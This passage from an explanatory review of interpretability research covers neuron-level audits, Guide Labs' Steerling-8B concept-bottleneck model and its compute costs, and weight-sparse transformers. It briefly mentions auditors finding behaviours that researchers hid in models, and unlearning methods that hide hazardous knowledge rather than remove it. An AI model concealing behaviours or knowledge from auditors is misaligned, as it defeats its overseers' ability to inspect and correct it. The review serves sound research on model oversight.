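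### Why the old and new percentages aren't comparable

The figures for modern language models count "poles" instead of neurons. In most current transformers, each feed-forward neuron computes something like this:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the token's running total, and g and u are lists of learned weights. SiLU acts as a gate whose output is close to zero when g · x is strongly negative and close to g · x when g · x is large and positive. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can act in two opposite directions, called poles.

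In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. The table compares these results with those for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019.

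| Audit | Model | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A written description predicts the neuron's activity well | 1.7 per cent of neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70 per cent of neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job, with offshoots allowed | About 90 per cent of poles |

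In the 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron from sample texts, and a model used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. A neuron could fail this test because it responded to unrelated things, because GPT-4 described it badly, or because the model made poor predictions from the description. The newer audits test whether the things that strongly activate a neuron are related.

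In one of Cammarata's own examples, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period. It passes the new test because it has one main job, but it might fail the old one because predictions of all its activity from the word "Titanic" would often be wrong. Counting poles raises the score further, because a neuron with a different job at each end counts as two clean poles.

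thezvi therefore warns against treating the change from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement. The GPT-2 XL comparison at least keeps the model the same. With a sample of 500, chance alone would shift the 70 per cent by only about four points either way, so the real uncertainty lies in what counts as one meaning.

That is also the first objection from Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Nanda thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

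Cammarata concedes much of this. The percentages depend on how much weak activity an auditor includes, and on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. He says he kept a number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he cares far more about why several meanings share a neuron. In the small samples he has examined most closely, about 97 per cent of the neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures when only strong activity was counted.

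### Stricter tests

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tries to support the claim with stronger evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, which raised its loss by 2.9 per cent. This small increase suggests that an auditor could reasonably ignore the weak activations.

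The paper calls this effect modest, and for most purposes it is, but a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computing power. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model of Chinchilla's size trained with a sixth of the computing power would have a loss only about 2.9 per cent higher. The weak activity is therefore too important to leave out of a complete explanation.

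Next, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested each description by giving it to a judge model, which could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a passage about Colorado, for example, is easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah.

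The other two checks are more demanding. In the first, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activity predicted from its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage where the neuron was strongly active. In the second, a model could use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a wrong description. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the rest, but Tigges and colleagues accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

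Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's running total as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, w. A tool called the J-lens relates that list to tokens the model could produce. If w mixed "John" with "blue", the neuron would push the model toward both words whenever it fired strongly in that direction.

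One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model name both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to combine hacking with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but its output adds "John" in both cases. The automated description of its activity doesn't mention that name. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

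They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so a researcher who has worked out what an output means in one layer doesn't have to start again in the next.

The 1 per cent figure suggests that earlier researchers were too pessimistic because they looked mainly at inputs. It doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent, because the John neuron would pass this test no matter how many unrelated subjects activated it. Explaining why the neuron fires for both a hacking tool and a Gospel still requires tracing the parts of the network that feed into it.

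### From the parts to the whole

Nanda's second objection is that listing what each neuron does would still not explain the model. In a deliberately silly example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with something that represents socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion possible pairs. Most pairs will never matter, but labels on single neurons don't show which ones do. The labels also don't explain attention.

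Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete understanding of a network. If 70 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons have one main meaning, about 92,000 don't. That hardly matters for explaining how the model completes a name, but it matters a lot for ruling out a hidden behaviour.

Cammarata replies that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, where each answer constrains the others. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and AI agents can do much of the work. He suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller mechanisms. His most hopeful conclusion, which he labels highly speculative, is that this might be most of what interpretability needs.

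The crossword comparison is limited because a crossword has a grid that shows where each answer begins and ends, and researchers have no equivalent for networks. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that the field still lacks a clear account of what a computation in a network is, and that the obvious ways of separating one circuit from another don't seem consistent. Cammarata's own view of neurons makes this problem more pressing. Hyperdimensional quotes him as saying that he now thinks of them "more as control flow", and that a neuron often opens or closes the way to a region of the network. If so, a neuron's job can't be separated from the parts around it.

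Researchers can judge progress by practical results without first settling what a circuit is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their meaning and tested them on safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. These results compare well with the record of autoencoders, especially since the neurons needed no extra training. Still, for detection, a developer with enough labelled examples will usually get better results by training a classifier without considering what the neurons mean.

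### Whether a redesign is still worth it

If Cammarata is mostly right, companies have less reason to adopt an architecture designed to be readable, especially if it needs extra computing power. A company could instead keep its existing model and pay for AI agents to map the neurons, without risking any loss of performance.

But the retrained InceptionV1 is also evidence that small changes to an architecture can make a network much easier to read. Engineers had introduced those changes to improve learning, and the readability was a side effect. If something similar holds for language models, developers could test how each proposed change affects interpretability as well as loss, and choose the more readable of two designs that perform equally well. They would need a reliable measure of interpretability, and Cammarata warns against optimising his cleanliness score directly. Neurons with accurate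 labels might also help with McGrath's plan to control what a model learns, because the labels would describe the network's own parts instead of an autoencoder's reconstruction.

Readable neurons would not make a network modular, however. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally stand for related concepts, so a person can follow how the model recalls the fact, but there is no single part to remove. In their second study, they examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who wants to remove that knowledge completely still has reason to want a network that keeps it in one place.

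## What named concepts inside a language model cost in performance

A company that wants a model's knowledge kept in known places, or wants labelled parts without having to search for them afterwards, has to build a different kind of model. The concept bottleneck is the design with the best evidence on how much this reduces performance, because Guide Labs has trained models of many sizes with and without one. The company concludes that the drop in performance is small and doesn't grow. Its data are consistent with that conclusion but don't rule out a large or growing drop.

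### Hard bottlenecks and side channels

The first part of a concept bottleneck model turns the input into a list of concepts, and the second predicts the answer from that list. A model that identifies birds might estimate the probability of each of three features, a red breast, a hooked beak and webbed feet, and then predict the species from those three numbers. If it misses the red breast and gets the species wrong, a person can correct that number and see whether the answer changes.

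In the original 2020 design, which Gao and colleagues call a hard bottleneck, the second part receives only the concepts. The concepts explain the answer completely because nothing else can influence it, but accuracy is often lower. If two species differ only in leg colour and leg colour isn't one of the concepts, the model can't distinguish them. Later designs add a side channel that carries unlabelled information past the concepts. This recovers accuracy, but the concepts then explain only part of the answer.

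Missing concepts are a much bigger problem in language, because the next word can depend on almost anything. Steerling-8B therefore has two side channels, one for concepts without names and one for everything left over.

### How Guide Labs built Steerling-8B

Guide Labs had to make its own list of concepts because existing lists were too narrow or consisted of single words. As Madsen and colleagues describe, the company split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model from the French company Mistral tagged each passage, producing 14 million different tags. Software sorted these into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. The company then dropped the incoherent clusters, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. That left 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them topics. A smaller model learned to apply these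 labels and then labeled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

Labelling takes about 2 per cent of the computing power used to train Steerling-8B. That estimate is for a labeller with 0.6 billion parameters processing 1.5 trillion tokens, at roughly two operations per parameter per token.

The names are good, but the labeller applies them imprecisely. In one test, nine people saw only the words most typical of a concept and judged whether these pointed to a single recognisable idea. They said yes in 55 per cent of cases and found the words incoherent in 17 per cent. In a follow-up on 34 concepts, people rated the machine's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other people 3.50. But the Mistral model rated the labeller's choices on new passages only 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

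The transformer inside Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens and generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Guide Labs chose this type partly because it is trained on text with hidden words, so a developer can hide a word in the prompt to estimate how much it affected the output without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

For each token, the transformer produces a list of numbers, h. An ordinary model would turn h directly into a score for every token that could appear there. Steerling-8B first rewrites it as a sum:

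h = named part + unnamed part + remainder

Each concept has its own vector, and the model gives each concept a strength between 0 and 1. The named part is the sum of the labelled concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its strength. The unnamed part is the same kind of sum for 101,196 other concepts that the model forms during training. The remainder is the rest of h. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score of each possible token splits into the same three parts. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to a prediction.

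Suppose the model is scoring the word "ballot" (the numbers here are invented). The concept "state elections" has a strength of 0.9, and its vector adds 3 to the score per unit of strength, so it contributes 2.7. An unnamed concept contributes 1.0 and the remainder 0.4, for a total of 4.1. If a developer sets "state elections" to zero and changes nothing else, the score falls by exactly 2.7, to 1.4.

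The split is exact only because Guide Labs defines the remainder as the difference between h and the two concept parts. Anyone could split an ordinary transformer's output just as exactly using meaningless concepts and a large remainder. Whether the concepts mean anything depends on three penalties that Guide Labs adds to the usual training loss.

The first penalty applies when the concept strengths disagree with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the model only has to detect the concept somewhere in it. If the strengths on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the model counts the concept as present with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Another penalty trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, which shrinks the remainder. The last penalty discourages named and unnamed concepts from carrying the same information.

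The model's early guesses about concepts are poor, so Guide Labs at first feeds the output layer the correct labels instead, then gradually withdraws them. In small trials, withdrawing them completely during the main training run did not reduce the model's ability, but the words that each concept promoted matched its name much less closely (about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7).

### What a slightly higher loss costs

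Suppose an ordinary model's loss L falls with computing power C like this:

L = constant × C^−0.06

Madsen and colleagues fitted this exponent to ordinary transformers that write from left to right. If a readable model's loss is higher by a fraction p at every C, it needs m times as much computing power to catch up, where:

(1 + p) × m^−0.06 = 1

m = (1 + p)^(1/0.06)

Making up for a 1 per cent higher loss therefore takes about 18 per cent more computing power. A 5 per cent higher loss takes about 2.3 times as much computing power to make up, and a 10 per cent higher loss about 4.9 times as much.

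This compute multiplier is the same at every scale, but it would grow with scale if the readable model had a worse exponent. Suppose the readable model's loss falls only as C^−0.055, and the two designs perform equally well at some small scale. After a thousandfold increase in computing power, the readable model needs 1.9 times as much compute as the ordinary one to reach the same loss, and after a millionfold increase it needs 3.5 times as much.

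A constant gap in loss can also take proportionally more computing power to close as models scale up, because loss levels off toward a floor. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model of Chinchilla's size needs about 2.2 times its original computing power to close a gap of 0.02. A model trained with a hundred times more computing power needs about 7 times its own original amount to close the same gap. Parallel loss curves are therefore not enough to show that a design's extra computing needs will stay manageable.

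### What the scaling study found

Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right transformers and diffusion models like the one in Steerling-8B, each with and without the concept module. They set four computing budgets for each of these four families. Within each budget, they trained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones less text, and fitted a curve to find the lowest achievable loss. Each family's exponent is the slope of a line through its four lowest losses, plotted against computing budget on logarithmic axes.

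| Family | Exponent (90 per cent range) | Fitted floor (90 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The losses of left-to-right and diffusion models measure different tasks, so only comparisons within each pair are meaningful.

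Guide Labs' earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, calls the cost a "fixed tax". In their summary of the newer study, Madsen and colleagues say that the readable models improve with "the same slope and a small constant gap". The table doesn't quite support this, because in both pairs the loss falls faster with concepts than without, by more than the stated uncertainty. Taken literally, these slopes imply that the readable models would catch up with the ordinary ones and then overtake them.

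The likely explanation is that the concept library puts the smallest readable models at a disadvantage, because every model has the same library. The smallest model has about 9 million parameters in its transformer and about 74 million in its concept module, which is 89 per cent of the total. In Steerling-8B the module's share is 4 per cent. The disadvantage shrinks as the models grow, so their loss falls faster than it would from growth alone. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the exponents look too steep.

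The same handicap probably explains the lower fitted floors. If the floors in the table were right, an ordinary diffusion model could never get below 2.66, even with unlimited size and data. Steerling-8B has already reached 2.72 on the same kind of measure, and it would be strange for a model with known flaws in its training to be so close to that limit. The ranges also overlap in both pairs.

If named concepts restricted large models more than small ones, the shrinking burden of the library could also hide the effect. Models large enough to make that burden negligible would reveal it, but the study's computing budgets are too small for that. Madsen and colleagues describe the budgets as covering three orders of magnitude, but the ones they list run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations, about a fiftyfold range, and no single family covers more than a 31-fold range. Steerling-8B used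 about 250 times as much computing power as the largest budget.

Steerling-8B, whose measured loss was 2.72, provides a test at a larger scale. A straight line fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.25, which was far too low. A formula that includes a minimum loss predicted 2.61, which is reasonably close for such a large extrapolation. But by the rule above, a loss 4 per cent higher than expected corresponds to about a doubling of computing power, so the forecast is too rough to show whether concepts worsen performance only slightly.

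A better test would compare Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model that lacked the concept module and was trained on the same data in the same way. Madsen and colleagues report no such model. Training Steerling-8B took 320 chips about three weeks, so training a second model would have been a substantial expense for a small company, but it would have shown the module's effect on performance much more directly than the fitted curves do.

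The module itself shouldn't add too many parameters if the library stays the same size. But Guide Labs eventually wants millions of concepts. At Steerling-8B's width, a million named concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now. That would be a much smaller share of a model with trillions of parameters.

### Comparisons with ordinary models

Steerling-8B has no twin, so the next best evidence is how it compares with other companies' models. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks before instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, and on six benchmarks after it, some of them different.

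| Model | Computing power relative to Steerling-8B | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | Not tested |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of its peers despite using much less computing power. This holds for the first set of averages, where the six peers have a mean of 57.8, but after instruction training Steerling-8B scores about a quarter less than the mean of the five peers tested.

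Before instruction training, Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes from one test of school maths, GSM8K, where it scores 44.4 per cent, compared with 13.1 for LLaMA2 and 17.4 for DeepSeek. On the other six tests it averages 52.9, slightly less than either. Its maths score was 14.0 before Guide Labs trained it on another 150 billion tokens, with extra maths and code, so the lead reflects the choice of data. Even so, Steerling-8B came close to these two ordinary models while using about half the computing power. That makes a very large penalty from named concepts less likely, though better data could have offset one.

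LLaDA is the most similar peer because it is also a diffusion model. It scores about 10 points higher before instruction training, with about twice the computing power. Under the power law above, doubling the computing power lowers the loss by only about 4 per cent, so the extra computing power probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

Some of the remaining shortfall is due to mistakes unrelated to concepts. Guide Labs hid more of the text as training went on, until typically only a fifth of the tokens were visible to the model. This had looked harmless in small trials, but in the full run the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The additional training raised it from 29.8 to 46.4 per cent, still below LLaDA's 65.9.

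All these peers are also several generations old. Steerling-8B shows that a model with a concept module can be roughly as capable as ordinary small models once were. The study does not compare it with a frontier model, where a multiplier of 2 would apply to a far larger cost.

### How much of a prediction the names explain

The loss in performance matters only relative to the gain in interpretability. Madsen and colleagues measured interpretability in four ways, and it improved on all four as the small models received more computing power. They also used the small models to forecast the results for Steerling-8B.

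| Measure | Better if | Forecast | Measured | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Share of the score from all concepts | Higher | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

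At this precision, the detection error is weak evidence that the model can detect concepts. The labeller assigns about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a typical passage, so nearly every correct answer is "absent". A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same low probability would also score about 0.002. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' post announcing the model, reports a more convincing figure. Given one passage that contains a concept and one that doesn't, the model gives the concept a higher strength in the first about 96 per cent of the time.

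The overlap was better than one of the study's two forecasting formulas predicted. It was much worse than the 0.62 predicted by the other formula, which accounts for model size and data separately and fits the small models better. Instruction training then nearly doubled the overlap.

The match between names and words is probably the most solid of the four, because nothing in the main training run directly rewards it. For a concept about academic publishers, good matches would include "Wiley" and "ISBN". But a language model assigns the scores, and 3.77 is between a partial match and a mostly good one.

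The share of the score is the most important measure but also the most misleading, because it combines named concepts with unnamed ones, which are three times as numerous. Madsen and colleagues don't break the 88 per cent down further, so named concepts could account for most of it or very little. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents only 50 of the unnamed concepts, about one in 2,000. Some of these are easy to recognise, such as British spelling or the word "you" in six languages.

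The formula also doesn't account for contributions that cancel out. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4, and the remainder adds 1. The formula adds the absolute values, 5, 4 and 1, so the named and unnamed concepts together make up 90 per cent of the total. But the final score is 2, and the remainder contributes half of it.

A more basic reason to doubt that the names explain most of what matters is that each concept has a single fixed vector, and only its strength changes with context. The names therefore explain what a sentence is about much better than why it is true. For example, an "arithmetic" concept can make digits more likely after "3 + 4 =", but if it favours 7 over 8 there, it also favours 7 over 8 after "3 + 5 =". The right digit has to come from the unnamed concepts, the remainder, or a combination of named concepts that together carry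 information that isn't in their names.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* describes the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the remainder as "three interpretable components". This overstates how interpretable the remainder is, since it is a list of unlabelled numbers like those in any other transformer.

Guide Labs tested a transformer of 1.5 billion parameters without the remainder, so that everything had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. The loss was clearly higher from the start and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings, accuracy fell from about 36 to 31 per cent. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder partly because they didn't know how this penalty would grow with scale.

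On the other hand, Guide Labs reports that removing the remainder from the finished 8-billion-parameter model makes only a small difference on several benchmarks. The remainder may be useful mainly during training, or larger models may need it less. Either would favor stricter designs. But these tests still let all the unnamed concepts through. The study has no version in which only named concepts reach the output, so it is still unknown how much performance a language model would lose if people could read it entirely through named concepts. The small loss that Guide Labs reports is for a model that can also use information outside the named concepts.

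### Control and outside scrutiny

Named concepts should also make a model easier to control. Guide Labs tested this on 72 random concepts by steering the model, which means adding a concept's vector inside the transformer while it generates text. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, for quality. At first, steering failed to bring out roughly a third of the concepts at any strength tested. After Guide Labs trained the model further for steering, the averages were 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Describing the concept in the prompt, which also works with an ordinary model, had scored 0.91 and 1.59 on the earlier version, so steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse writing.

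A sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. This is wrong at the output layer, where changing one concept's strength while holding the rest fixed changes the scores by a known amount. The objection is stronger for the transformer underneath, which could select the word "ballot" for reasons nobody can see and then raise the strength of "state elections" to produce it. The explanation would correctly report what the last layer added up but omit why the model chose the word.

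Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in the result. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) present a platform built on Steerling-8B and invite potential partners to get in touch. The company has released the model's weights, so outsiders can check some of its claims, and has been fairly open about what went wrong in training. In Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, a developer runs the model on a small NVIDIA machine and explains how the concept layer works. But no outside group seems to have repeated the scaling study, and outsiders can't tell from the weights alone how well the same model would have performed without its concepts.

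## Whether networks with few connections are easier to read

Steerling-8B's named concepts come just before its output, and the transformer that feeds them is as hard to interpret as any other. Some researchers try to make a network's internals readable by limiting its connections. In a transformer whose running total is 2,048 numbers long, a simple feed-forward neuron reads from and writes to all of those numbers, so tracing it means following 4,096 connections. If training forces 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero, the neuron keeps about four connections.

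When a network has few connections, spreading a concept over many neurons would use up too many of them, so training favours solutions that keep each concept in a few neurons. This approach works fairly well in small models, but it takes so much extra computing power that it is unlikely to produce a leading model.

### Two earlier attempts

In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried to get readable neurons by changing the function that each layer of neurons applies. They called the new function SoLU, for softmax linear unit:

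SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the neurons' activations, and softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest share going to the largest activation. If one of four neurons is at 4 and the others are at 0, multiplying each activation by its share leaves the active one at about 3.8. If all four are at 2, each drops to 0.5. The function thus discourages a network from spreading a concept over several neurons.

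Evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from could quickly suggest a meaning for 60 per cent of the neurons with SoLU, compared with 35 per cent without it. But SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding a rescaling step restored the performance, perhaps because it amplified weak activations that SoLU had suppressed. The researchers suspected that these activations represented concepts that didn't correspond to any single neuron and were now even harder to find. A larger share of readable neurons therefore doesn't prove that more of the computation is readable.

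In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, each connection applies a learned curve to its input instead of multiplying it by one weight, and the neurons add up the results. To multiply two positive numbers, a KAN could pass each through a logarithm curve, add the results, and pass the sum through an exponential curve. Someone who plotted the three curves could recognise the formula.

KANs suit small problems of this kind. Gao and colleagues note in their survey of readable designs that researchers can sometimes prune a trained KAN and turn it into a short mathematical expression. But they also cite tests in which KANs needed much more computing, trained less stably and performed worse than ordinary networks as the model or the number of inputs grew. Larger KANs would also be harder to read. A single layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs would have over 4 million curves, too many for anyone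 to make sense of, even if each one were clear.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the number of connections directly. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each gradient update, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero.

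Suppose a matrix has four weights, only two of which can be nonzero. They start at 0.8, −0.3, 0 and 0, and an update changes them to 0.7, −0.2, 0.25 and 0.05. The program keeps 0.7 and 0.25 and sets the others to zero, so the third connection replaces the second. Gradient descent usually struggles with either-or choices, but here it still computes how each missing weight would affect the loss, so a useful connection can come back.

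The network starts with all its connections, and the number allowed falls over the first half of training until about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. The researchers also added one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but each has an obvious meaning, and the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

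### Isolating the circuit for one task

The OpenAI team then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. Every small part of the network, or node, got a switch. Switching a node off froze its activity at its average over the training text. Gradient descent adjusted the switches to reduce this score:

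task loss + λ × (number of nodes left on)

The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The target was a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with few zero weights) that had a similar loss on the training text. When the team instead removed only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running, performance on the task collapsed.

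The circuit for closing quotations has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. A second neuron's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's output as its value, so it copies the type of mark from there. A positive value raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

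Another circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a high average indicates a list inside a list. But the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, while in 80 tokens they give 0.025, less than a single bracket gives in 20. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted that the full model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

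The explanation predicted a fault that nobody had yet observed, which is better evidence of understanding than the size of the circuit. But the team interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The researchers also had to tidy the bracket circuit somewhat by hand. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

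### Whether a small circuit is the right one

A search that can switch off thousands of nodes may find a small circuit that the full model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and also found smaller circuits on two tasks, though the advantage was weaker on a third. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, where the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she".

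In another test, the model had to supply the final pronoun in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used to find circuits, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Many of the extracted circuits did rely on it, and they got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

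Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but in Drori's models it left circuits of about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Drori blames this on the search for circuits rather than on sparse training itself.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this kind of search by studying one weight at a time. They deleted the weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For the rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to repair at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere could repair at most 25 per cent. The rule also had to work reliably on new text.

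About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that passed, as did 10 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. Part of this gap is probably because a dense model has many more weights, so deleting one changes little and leaves less to explain. Even in the best case, about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

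Single neurons in the sparse model can also respond to more than one thing. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) present a public viewer for the model in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, though they say the viewer is not yet fully validated. One neuron responds to the Python keyword "for" when its activity is positive and to the function "sorted" when its activity is negative. Cammarata would count these as two clean poles.

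### Why it costs so much

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. That multiplier is far larger than any plausible one for Steerling-8B. Under Guide Labs' fitted power law, a multiplier of 100 corresponds to a loss about 32 per cent higher.

Current chips account for much of this. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply matrices, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. The matrix units work on solid blocks of numbers and can't skip zeros scattered among them. A developer can use them anyway and waste 999 of every 1,000 multiplications, or skip the zeros on the slower circuits. Going by peak speeds, skipping should be faster once fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero. In practice, the OpenAI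 team found it was faster below 1 per cent.

NVIDIA's chips can also save work when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed. A chip built for scattered zeros would need wiring from any place in memory to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. Weight-sparse models are therefore a clear example of Hooker's hardware lottery, except that better hardware would not make them as efficient as dense models. Training is a further problem because the program computes an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which missing connections to restore.

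Scale also affects readability. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its ability and its circuits. Allowing more nonzero weights or training on more text also improved its ability, but generally made its circuits larger. The team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, still describes that as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses networks with 416 million parameters, but the sparsest, with 90 per cent of its weights at zero, has only about 42 million nonzero weights.

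The OpenAI team hopes to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, which was released in 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so a sparse equivalent would take between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 if sparse training still required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. That is roughly 400 to 4,000 times as much as Steerling-8B used. A large company could afford this for research, but the result would be about six years behind the models it sells. The team thinks such networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

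### Less drastic kinds of sparsity

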